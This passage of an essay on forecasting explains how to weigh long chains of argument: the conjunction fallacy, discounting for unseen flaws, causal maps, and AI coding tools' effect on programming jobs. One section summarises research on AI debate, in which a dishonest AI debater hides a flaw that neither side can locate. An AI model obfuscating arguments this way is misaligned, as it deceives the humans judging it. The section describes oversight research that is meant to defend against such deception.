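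The last step is to estimate the opposite outcome using its own chain of requirements, as Soares suggests. Negating each premise of the original argument is not enough. Carlsmith did this and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but that follows automatically from his original 5%. Soares points out that the negated version needs only one premise to fail, so middling probabilities push it towards certainty, just as listing many routes to a disaster can make the disaster look too likely. In a chain for the good outcome, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to sound modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%.

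A person who accepted both chains would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of survival at 22.5%, leaving 72.5% unaccounted for. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements, and he is surely right. Suppose survival is certain if all three are met and has a 30% chance otherwise. The chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. The two estimates still add up to only 51%, so at least one of them must be too low.

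## Why an argument can feel decisive, and how far to trust it

A reader can follow one chain of steps towards catastrophe and another towards survival, find both reasonable, and end up with probabilities that can't both be right. So feeling convinced is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. Part of the feeling comes from how people react to details and explanations, and part from how arguments reach us, since most of those we hear have already persuaded somebody else. Even readers who know this will miss some flaws, so a forecast needs to allow for them.

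### Why details and explanations persuade

The standard experiments come from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In one, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then chose which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

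This is the conjunction fallacy. The students seem to have judged how well each description matched Linda, and the feminist detail improves the match while lowering the probability. Expertise did little to prevent the mistake. Doctors made it about patients' symptoms in 91% of cases on average, and 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses also made it.

The experiment most relevant to arguments about AI took place in July 1982 at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for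 both events, more than three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a plausible cause draws attention to the wrong probability. The forecasters needed P(invasion and suspension), but people more naturally think about P(suspension|invasion), which is much higher. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.3%. Someone who starts from the 30% is unlikely to lower their estimate enough.

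These forecasters worked in separate groups, so none contradicted themselves. The second group may also have had a good reason for its higher figure, if the scenario reminded them of a cause the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's figure was too low, because the chance of a suspension includes every suspension that follows an invasion. So a scenario can usefully remind people of what might happen even if it is a bad way to measure how likely that is.

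Asking for counts helps. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) cite a study in which only 22% of people made the mistake when they estimated how many out of 100 people would fit each description. In their own experiment with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced the mistake in judgements about people, but not in problems about drawing poker chips. Counts don't eliminate the mistake, though. Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated an experiment of this kind with 1,032 participants and still found it for Linda, but probably not for a second character called James. A forecaster can use the same method by imagining 1,000 possible futures, counting those with an invasion, and then counting how many of those include a suspension.

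Explaining or imagining a possibility also makes people think it more likely to be true, according to experiments that Koehler (1991) reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. The participants had to assume for a while that the possibility was true, and this changed how they framed the problem, how they weighed the evidence and what information they looked for, in ways that favored it over the alternatives. According to Hirt and a colleague, just picking out one future event to think about can be enough to make it seem more likely. Tešić and Hahn add that people believe some explanations, such as simple ones, more readily than others.

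Following any long argument involves the same kind of temporary belief, because you have to grant each step to see what comes next. So it is worth writing down an estimate before reading a detailed scenario, and explaining afterwards how the opposite could happen. The effect also complicates the advice to imagine the early stages of a chain before estimating the later ones. Imagining the early stages tends to make them seem more likely, so it is better to write down their probabilities first.

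### The arguments that reach us

Hardly anyone hears a random sample of the arguments on a topic. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, worries about this in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. A small and intelligent community has spent years working out why AI might be catastrophic, and Sempere thinks no community has put the same effort into the case against. A colleague in Sempere's forecasting group compares the situation to Christian apologetics, because far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will usually work on something else, so the best sceptical arguments may never be written.

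Because the view's defenders have built up a stock of answers, winning most of the debates is weak evidence that they are right. The colleague adds that this doesn't make the view wrong, since defenders of evolution have built up a similar stock of answers to creationists.

A small calculation shows how weak the evidence is when you can find no flaw in an argument. Suppose an author has a 90% chance of producing such an argument if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. One author's success is then nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this figure a *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times as probable an observation is under one explanation as under another. If you gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand, you should now give it 50%.

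Now suppose that 20 authors try independently, and you hear only the best result. Even if the claim is false, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

If the claim is true, success is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is now 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.14, so your 10% should rise only to 11%. The argument might be identical in both cases, but how much it should change your estimate depends on how many people were looking for such an argument and what happened to the failed attempts.

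When the ratio falls to 1, an argument is no evidence. Scott Alexander describes reaching that point in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history in *Ages in Chaos*, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and found each obviously correct in turn. He got out by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he should accept what professors of archaeology believe.

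Readers can test their own sense of conviction by reading the best cases for several incompatible conclusions in a field. If all of them seem decisive, feeling convinced is no guide to what is true there. Alexander limits the policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

Deferring to respectable opinion is also risky, because experts and persuasive arguments can both be on the wrong side, as they were on compulsory sterilisation. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics comments under the essay that nearly everyone involved, up to the US Supreme Court, had very convincing arguments for the practice. When the Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons.

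### Arguments that can support anything

A single reasoner who wants a particular conclusion can keep trying arguments until one seems to support it. Belief bias, the tendency to find steps more convincing when they lead to something we already believe, shortens the search.

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to argue for "something that you already decided elsewhere for other reasons". He calls this difficulty galaxy brain resistance, after the internet slang for overly clever reasoning. He compares it to falsifiability in science, because a style of argument that can justify any conclusion doesn't support any particular one.

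You can test an argument by checking whether the same reasoning would support other conclusions. An engineer with a well-paid offer from a company that is building the most powerful AI it can might reason that somebody will take the job anyway, so it had better be somebody who cares about safety. That reasoning would justify taking almost any job at almost any company. It could still be right in this case, but the engineer would need a reason specific to this job, such as having the authority to stop a release.

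Buterin recommends having some firm moral rules that clever reasoning can't override, and avoiding incentives that would distort your thinking. He advises would-be AI safety researchers not to work for companies that speed up progress towards fully autonomous frontier AI. This rule would also exclude an engineer who really could have stopped a dangerous release, so it is a good rule only if people talk themselves into such jobs more often than they do good there.

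Numerical models can be adjusted just as easily to give a desired answer. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, mentions a saying in its author's Finnish city that a skilled user of Excel can justify any decision. Politicians who want a railway assume that many drivers will switch to trains, and their opponents assume that few will. Each assumption can look reasonable on its own. If a forecast multiplies ten inputs, raising each by 20% makes the result 6.2 times as large and lowering each by 20% cuts it to about a ninth, a 58-fold difference between the two totals.

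The post mainly criticizes the use of stories as arguments about AI, as in the scenario AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the book's parables can be read as supporting opposite conclusions. In it, a king threatens to execute alchemists who fail to make gold, and they try anyway. The post's author first took the gold to stand for godlike AI that can't be made, and the king's threat for the bankruptcy of companies that promised it. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for alignment and the king for an AI that kills everyone.

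One commenter replied that the post demands academic consensus but cites only two blog posts against AI 2027's models, and that its paragraph on models is closer to a narrative than to evidence. Another asked what would count as evidence by a neutral standard. This second commenter argued that peer review doesn't guarantee reliable results, and that the trends and benchmarks behind short timelines are evidence, even if they are weak. The commenter also said that keeping to the status quo is a decision too, and one people must often make without good studies. The author answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. The commenter replied that better evidence for one cause doesn't show that it does more good, though very uncertain estimates should count for less.

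The post is right that a coherent story adds no support beyond the evidence for its steps, as the Istanbul experiment also suggests. But the commenter's approach to weak evidence seems better than excluding it. In January 2026 the author denied that METR's time-horizon trend was evidence of progress even in real-world programming. AI agents now complete long programming jobs, which suggests that the trend deserved some weight.

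### Allowing for a flaw nobody has found

The discount should have a size. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to calculate it. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*, which here includes having an adequate model and correct arithmetic. The report can't fully allow for its own mistakes. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", then

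P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

This is the earlier formula for a single premise, applied to a whole argument. P(X|not A) is the *fallback*, the probability you would give X if the argument turned out to be flawed.

Consider a reassuring argument that leads to a risk of 0.1%. You have checked it and found nothing wrong, but you think there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and your fallback is 10%. Then

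P(X) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.005 ≈ 0.6%

The answer is six times the argument's own figure, and most of it comes from the cases where the argument is flawed. Now take an alarming argument that leads to 99%, with a 20% chance of a flaw and the same fallback:

P(X) = 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.792 + 0.02 ≈ 81%

The result always lies between the argument's figure and the fallback, so very low estimates usually go up and very high ones go down. The chance of a flaw also limits how high the result can go. With a 20% chance of a flaw and a 10% fallback, the result can't exceed 82%, even if the argument's figure is 100%. Going higher requires a reason to think a flaw is less likely, or another argument for the same conclusion.

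Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on how common flaws are. By one statistical estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to retraction, so the real rate of flaws is higher. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

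Forecasts of AI are probably less reliable than typical scientific papers, because they have no settled theory to start from. Both of the models discussed earlier, Cotra's and the one behind AI 2027, needed corrections that moved their dates by years. Critics studied those two closely because they were famous, but nothing suggests that obscure forecasts contain fewer mistakes. So 20% seems a modest estimate of the chance that a long argument about AI has a serious flaw.

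Physics is a good test case because the stakes and the standards are both high. Before the RHIC particle collider started running in New York, a safety analysis estimated that the chance of it producing matter that would destroy the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

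The analysis was in fact mistaken to rely on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural collisions, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

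In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave much smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, when discussing such experiments, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a trillion. The product, 10⁻²⁴, is still 10¹⁶ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ can describe what follows from a theory, but it is hardly a reasonable degree of belief.

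A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Mangano and a colleague gave a good example when they argued that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. First, they argued, any black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, black holes that didn't evaporate could be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. Third, even stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 5% chance of being flawed, all three would fail together only about once in 8,000 times. That calculation would not apply to three arguments about AI that all rely on the same idea of "goal-directed" systems, because a flaw in that idea could undermine all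 of them.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their formula also applies to their own paper. In one of their examples, they raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the result is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Where the fallback comes from

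The fallback, which is the probability of X given that this argument fails, is usually the hardest number to choose. The natural way to find it is to set the argument aside and use whatever other evidence you have, such as a record of similar events, a separate argument, or the estimate you wrote down before you heard this one. You can also use expert opinion, unless the experts got it from the same argument, in which case you would be counting that argument twice.

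How much the fallback matters depends on the argument's own figure:

| Fallback | Argument leads to 0.1%, with a 5% chance of a flaw | Argument leads to 99%, with a 20% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 79% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 81% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 85% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 89% |

From the top row to the bottom, the low estimate becomes about 18 times as large, but the high one barely changes in practical terms. Someone who offers a very reassuring number therefore needs to explain the fallback, while someone who offers a very alarming one mainly needs to explain why a flaw is unlikely.

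Sempere recommends asking explicitly what the risk would be if a model is wrong, and says that some of those most worried about AI don't seem to do this. He also suggests that the higher an estimate is, the more unknown factors should move it towards 50%. But the formula doesn't support 50% as a general target, because if the event would be very unlikely without the argument, a possible flaw should pull the estimate towards that low figure.

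Suppose Bob has a one in ten million chance of winning a fair lottery. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that the draw might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. Our estimate of his chance if the draw is rigged is therefore also one in ten million, so the possible flaw doesn't change the overall estimate. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping it could end the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

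The Large Hadron Collider was harder because a mechanism was at least imaginable. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and that its safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the fallback then had to be below

1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.15%

They thought such a low figure needed its own argument. Critics could fairly reply that the fallback is low for nearly any disaster that nobody has observed. Working backwards doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows which number the two sides must defend.

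A flaw also doesn't always destroy an argument. The corrections to the AI 2027 model, for example, changed its forecast but left the model usable. A third case in the formula can account for repairable flaws. In the alarming example, suppose half of the possible flaws are repairable and would leave an estimate of 60%. The total becomes 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 86%, up from 81%.

### When everyone knows there is a flaw but nobody can find it

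It can be reasonable to doubt an argument without saying which step is wrong, as research on AI *debate* shows. Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs argue, breaking a large claim into smaller ones until they reach something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of this method called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can find it.

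Their example uses a very large number *x* that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that *x* isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, which could take an impossibly long time to find. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater has to choose one to attack without knowing which are false. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater divides it again.

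Testing each step separately would not expose such an argument. Suppose it has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and nothing indicates which. Each step has a 99% chance of being true, so each would pass careful inspection. Multiplying these probabilities as if the steps were independent gives a 37% chance that every step is true, but the correct figure is zero because one step is known to be false.

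The honest debater knows the argument is flawed because the quick test provides separate evidence about the conclusion. Such evidence makes it reasonable to reject an argument even when you can't find the mistake. If you have no separate evidence, failing to find a mistake shows only that any mistake isn't easy to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover earns rewards by showing that a probability is too high or too low, then picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only guess, so whichever one it picks is probably true and the estimator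 is off by only 10%. After another round like this, the error is about 1%, and the prover gains almost nothing.

They prove that, under this protocol, an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive reward, however powerful the estimator is. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, using an amount of computation that is limited relative to the prover's. So if training reaches the kind of equilibrium they describe, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

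These results depend on strong assumptions. The human judgement at the end must be right, and the honest prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim that comes up. Each claim must divide into only a few subclaims at a time, because the estimator's computation grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

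The paper is itself an example of how a flaw can go unnoticed. Its main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

### One long chain or several short arguments

Suppose each subclaim in an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. A small ρ means the argument tolerates errors well. This definition of stability is useful well beyond AI debate.

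Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The majority would disappear only if a quarter of the favourable studies turned out unfavourable, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. In a chain where every step must hold, one error is enough to break the argument. The errors might never coincide, so their risks can add up, and ρ equals the number of steps. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most an 8% chance of changing, while a chain of 30 steps can have a 60% chance of failing.

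In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a similar contrast between two ways of making decisions. In *sequence thinking*, you build one model of the question, make your best guess at each step, and accept whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, you look at the question from several perspectives, work out which decision each one supports, and weigh the results against each other. You also limit the influence of any perspective you aren't confident in.

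The formula for a flawed argument limits how far one argument can move a probability, but not how far a claim about enormous stakes can move a decision. Suppose a health programme will save 100 lives, and a long argument implies that an AI project would save ten million. Even if you think the argument has a 99.9% chance of being worthless, the project's expected benefit is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 lives. A sequence thinker would have to fund the project, but a cluster thinker could refuse because every other perspective favours the health programme.

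There is a decent defence of refusing. The author could as easily have written ten billion as ten million. If larger claims are more likely to be wrong, the 0.1% chance that the argument is sound should fall as the claimed benefit rises. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions but valued sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion. That seems sensible, because critics can see where to object to a written sequence, while a weighing of perspectives can easily hide a prejudice.

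### When a long chain deserves trust

Mathematicians rely on arguments with thousands of steps, often rightly. In a machine-checked proof, a program such as Lean checks every step against fixed rules of logic. A person who gets 99.9% of steps right would finish a 1,000-step proof without a mistake only 37% of the time, but the program's reliability hardly falls as the proof gets longer. The terms also can't change meaning halfway through, because each has one formal definition.

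The remaining risks, which have little to do with length, are that the checking program has a bug or that the formal statement doesn't express what people think it does. A machine check would probably have exposed the error in the first version of the debate theorem, but it could not have shown that real human arguments are stable. Similarly, a program could confirm that Carlsmith's conclusion follows from his premises, but it could not determine whether companies will deploy unsafe systems.

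Outside mathematics, a long chain of reasoning can still be trustworthy if people can check its intermediate results. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. They also recommend having others repeat the calculations independently, and having one team argue that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. An argument about AI in 2040 deserves more confidence if its early steps led to predictions for 2026 that came true, though those successes directly support only the steps they tested.

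### Strange arguments that are true

Alexander acknowledges that if everyone discounted every strange argument, people would miss the true ones. He writes that people who take odd ideas seriously are more likely to end up as cranks or even terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that some basic belief is wrong. He is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously and others discount them.

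A discount is also much milder than a dismissal. Suppose you gave a disaster a 1% chance until you heard a strange argument that puts it at 90%. You can't find a flaw, but given the subject and the people who spread the argument, you think it has only a 20% chance of being sound. If your fallback is still 1%, the total is

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 18.8%

You still think the argument is probably wrong, but the risk you should plan for is almost 19 times as high as before. That would justify a good deal of research and some precautions, though perhaps not abandoning your career. Research often takes little effort compared with what could be lost, so an argument can be worth investigating long before you have enough reason to believe it.

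The discount should also apply to arguments whose conclusions feel normal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps led to a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which many people would find more comfortable than a high chance of catastrophe. If their argument has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a reader would fall back on an estimate of 30% in that case, the overall chance becomes about 6%. A reader who discounts only alarming arguments is treating "nothing much will happen" as a fact, but it is also a forecast that needs an argument.

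## Mapping the pathways from cause to outcome

You can test every link in an argument, allow for hidden flaws, and still get the forecast wrong, because the cause may also affect the outcome in ways the argument leaves out. For example, AI coding tools reduce the work that goes into each piece of software, but they also make software cheaper, so people may order more of it. Someone who considers only one of these effects can be confident about what will happen to programmers' jobs and still be wrong.

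A *causal map* is a diagram of the causes of an outcome, with arrows for the influences between them. A chain is a single route through the map.

### Working back from the outcome

It is best to start from the outcome. People who start from the technology tend to list many effects that have little to do with the question. The outcome should be specific, such as the number of hours of programming that American employers will pay for in 2030.

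The next step is to ask what directly determines that quantity. Here, total hours equal the number of software projects times the hours per project, so the map has an arrow from each of these factors to the outcome. The same question then applies to each factor. Hours per project depend on the time spent writing code, reviewing it and deciding what to build. The number of projects depends on their price, among other things, and the price depends partly on the hours. AI enters the map only several steps back from the outcome.

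Each item has to be something that can go up or down. "The economics of software" can't, but "the price of a typical project" can. You can then mark each arrow with a plus if more of the cause raises the effect, a minus if it lowers the effect, and a question mark if you don't know. Delays go on the map too:

| Cause | Effect | Sign | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding tools | Hours writing code, per project | − | Months |
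| AI coding tools | Hours reviewing code, per project | ? | Months |
| Hours writing or reviewing code | Total hours per project | + | None |
| Total hours per project | Price of a project | + | Months to years |
| Price of a project | Number of projects | − | Months to years |
| Total hours per project | Total programming hours | + | None |
| Number of projects | Total programming hours | + | None |
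| Number of projects | Software in use | + | Months |
| Software in use | Number of projects | + | Years |

The delays matter because the forecast is for a particular date. If the tools save labour within months but prices take three years to fall, programming work could shrink in 2027 and recover by 2030. A forecaster asked about 2027 and another asked about 2030 would then give opposite answers from the same map, and both could be right.

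The last two rows form a feedback loop. New software needs maintenance and upgrades, which are projects too. Suppose every ten projects eventually lead to three more, which lead to 0.9 more, and so on. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 times the original number. If every ten projects led to ten or more, the total would grow without limit. To calculate with a loop, you can turn it into ordinary chains by treating each year's value as a separate item, so that projects in 2027 affect software in use in 2028, which affects projects in 2029.

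A map could go on forever, so you need a rule for stopping. A reasonable one is to stop at any cause that wouldn't change the forecast even if you were badly wrong about it. The price of AI tools can be such a cause. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that by April 2026 one software company was spending $856 a month per active developer on Claude Code, its main coding tool. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, doubling the price of the tool would add about 5% to the combined cost. That is too little to justify tracing the price back to chip factories and power plants. But the spending had been $42 nine months earlier. If it rose another tenfold, it would be more than half the cost of the developer, and the price of computing would belong on the map.

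### Multiplying along a route and adding across routes

In *Statistical Methods in Biology*, the geneticist Sewall Wright (1931) described a method for calculating with such diagrams, which he called path coefficients. Each arrow gets a number. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* explains that this number is the expected change in the effect when its cause changes and the other causes stay fixed, with both changes measured in standard deviations.

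Suppose X affects Y directly and also through M. In a linear model, leaving out other causes,

M = aX

Y = bM + cX

Substituting for M gives

Y = (ab + c)X

The effect of X on Y through M is the product of the two links, ab. Adding the direct effect, c, gives the total effect, ab + c. If a = 0.5, b = −0.8 and c = 0.3, the total is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so X slightly lowers Y even though its direct effect raises Y. Effects also tend to shrink along longer routes, since three links of 0.5 in a row pass on only an eighth of the original change.

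Wright's own rule was about correlations, so it also counts routes through a common cause. But if two things are correlated only because a third affects both, changing one does nothing to the other. The effect of changing X depends only on the routes that follow the arrows forward from X.

He illustrated the method with intelligence test scores that Burks had collected from Californian families. Among about 200 adopted children, a child's score had a correlation of 0.29 with the home environment and 0.23 with the adoptive parents' scores. If the parents' scores were linked to the child's only through the home, the product rule requires 0.29 × r = 0.23, where r is the correlation between the parents' scores and the home environment. That gives r = 0.79. Burks had not calculated this correlation for the adoptive families, but in similar families with their own children it was 0.86, which is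 fairly close.

A standard regression gave the home environment an effect of +0.35 on adopted children and −0.13 on their parents' biological children, as if a better home harmed the second group. Wright attributed the negative estimate to the omission of heredity, a second pathway from parents to their biological children. Once he drew that pathway, a single positive effect of the home fitted both groups, so leaving it out had been enough to reverse the sign of the home's estimated effect on biological children.

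The fuller diagram had five unknown numbers and only four equations, and Wright could solve it only by taking a fifth equation from the adoption data. He warned that a diagram is "only too likely" to have more unknowns than knowns, and that nobody should then put numbers on it without new facts. Most maps of what AI will do also have more unknowns than knowns, but they are still useful for showing which fact to look for.

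### When the routes have opposite signs

If you have no numbers, you might hope that plus and minus signs would be enough. The computer scientist Michael Wellman worked out in 1990 what signs can and can't tell you, and Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, restate his definitions. X has a positive influence on Z if, for every threshold z and every setting of Z's other direct causes,

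P(Z ≤ z | higher X) ≤ P(Z ≤ z | lower X)

In other words, raising X never makes low values of Z more likely. A negative influence reverses the inequality.

Signs combine along a route as they do in multiplication, so a route with an even number of minus signs raises the outcome and one with an odd number lowers it. If all the routes have the same sign, the total effect has that sign too, but if they differ, the signs alone can't determine the total. Liu and Wellman's example is a flu shot, which makes flu less likely but makes your arm hurt. Both flu and pain reduce wellbeing, so the route through flu is positive and the route through pain is negative. The sign of the shot's total effect on wellbeing is therefore uncertain, as is its effect on everything further along, such as whether to see a doctor.

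The map of programming work has the same problem. The labour-saving route runs from AI tools to coding time (−), to hours per project (+), to total hours (+). It has one minus sign, so it reduces total hours. The demand route runs from AI tools to coding time (−), to hours per project (+), to price (+), to number of projects (−), to total hours (+). Its two minus signs cancel, so it increases total hours. The signs alone can't show which effect is larger.

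You may not need numbers for the whole map, though. Liu and Wellman tested a method that calculates a little at a time and stops as soon as the sign is clear. They ran it on thousands of random networks that started with ten items each. On average, it needed 70% of the steps of a full calculation in networks with about 14 arrows left after pruning, and 85% in networks with about 27. This saves a computer a modest amount of work, but a person can often do better by first looking for where the routes conflict. Here, the most useful number is how many more projects people would order if software were cheaper.

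### AI coding tools and programmers' jobs

Suppose AI reduces the labour each project needs by 40%, and the number of projects rises by 50%. Total labour becomes

0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90

which is a fall of 10%. If projects rise by 80% instead, it becomes

0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08

which is a rise of 8%. The tools are equally good in both cases. The premise "AI writes code faster" is about the first factor only, and the sign of the answer depends on the second. Demand for scans played the same part in the radiologists' case.

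Adding the percentages (−40 + 50) would have given a rise of 10%, which has the wrong sign. Wright's rule adds effects across routes, but here the two factors multiply, so the model isn't linear. Taking logarithms fixes this, because ln 0.6 + ln 1.5 = −0.51 + 0.41 = −0.10, or a fall of about 10%.

To keep total labour constant when the tools save a fraction f of the labour per project, the number of projects must rise by a factor of 1/(1 − f):

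| Labour saved per project | Rise in projects needed to keep total labour constant |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |

The growth in demand needed to maintain programming employment rises much faster than the share of labor AI saves. Programming jobs could therefore grow while the tools are mediocre and shrink once they are very good, even if buyers respond to prices in the same way throughout. A few years of rising employment would be weak evidence about what happens when AI can do 80% of the work.

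We can also ask how strongly buyers would have to respond to lower prices to keep total labour constant. Economists measure this response by the *price elasticity of demand*, which is about 1 if a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%. If labour is the whole cost of a project and buyers get the entire saving, the price falls by 40%, and an elasticity of 1 is enough. If labour is only 70% of the cost, the price falls by 28%, and the elasticity has to be about 1.6. If companies also keep half of the saving as profit, the price falls by only 14%, and the elasticity has to be 3.4. So someone who expects higher demand to save programmers' jobs has to make a claim about profit margins as well as about buyers.

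### What two studies measured

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

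Output per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of the rise happened for everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of that part was due to AI. Their main estimate is that a developer's own AI use multiplied output by 1.46. For the company as a whole, they estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

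The study also measures the length of one of the delays on the map. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain was associated with further use. The company took ten months to get close to its target. Anyone measuring the effect after a few weeks would have thought the tools did very little.

The gain weakened at code review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses slow damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The table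 has a question mark for review hours because more code needs more review, but the company responded partly by reviewing less of it by hand. The gain was also smaller in older parts of the codebase, at about 12% (and possibly zero), compared with 44% in newer parts.

For a rough estimate to use in the map, suppose a project takes the same number of pull requests as before. If output per developer is 1.46 times as high, the project needs 32% less labour, and if it is 2.09 times as high, the project needs 52% less. The 40% in the example is between the two. The saving could be smaller or larger, because developers also do work that never appears in a pull request and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with no limits on spending on AI tools.

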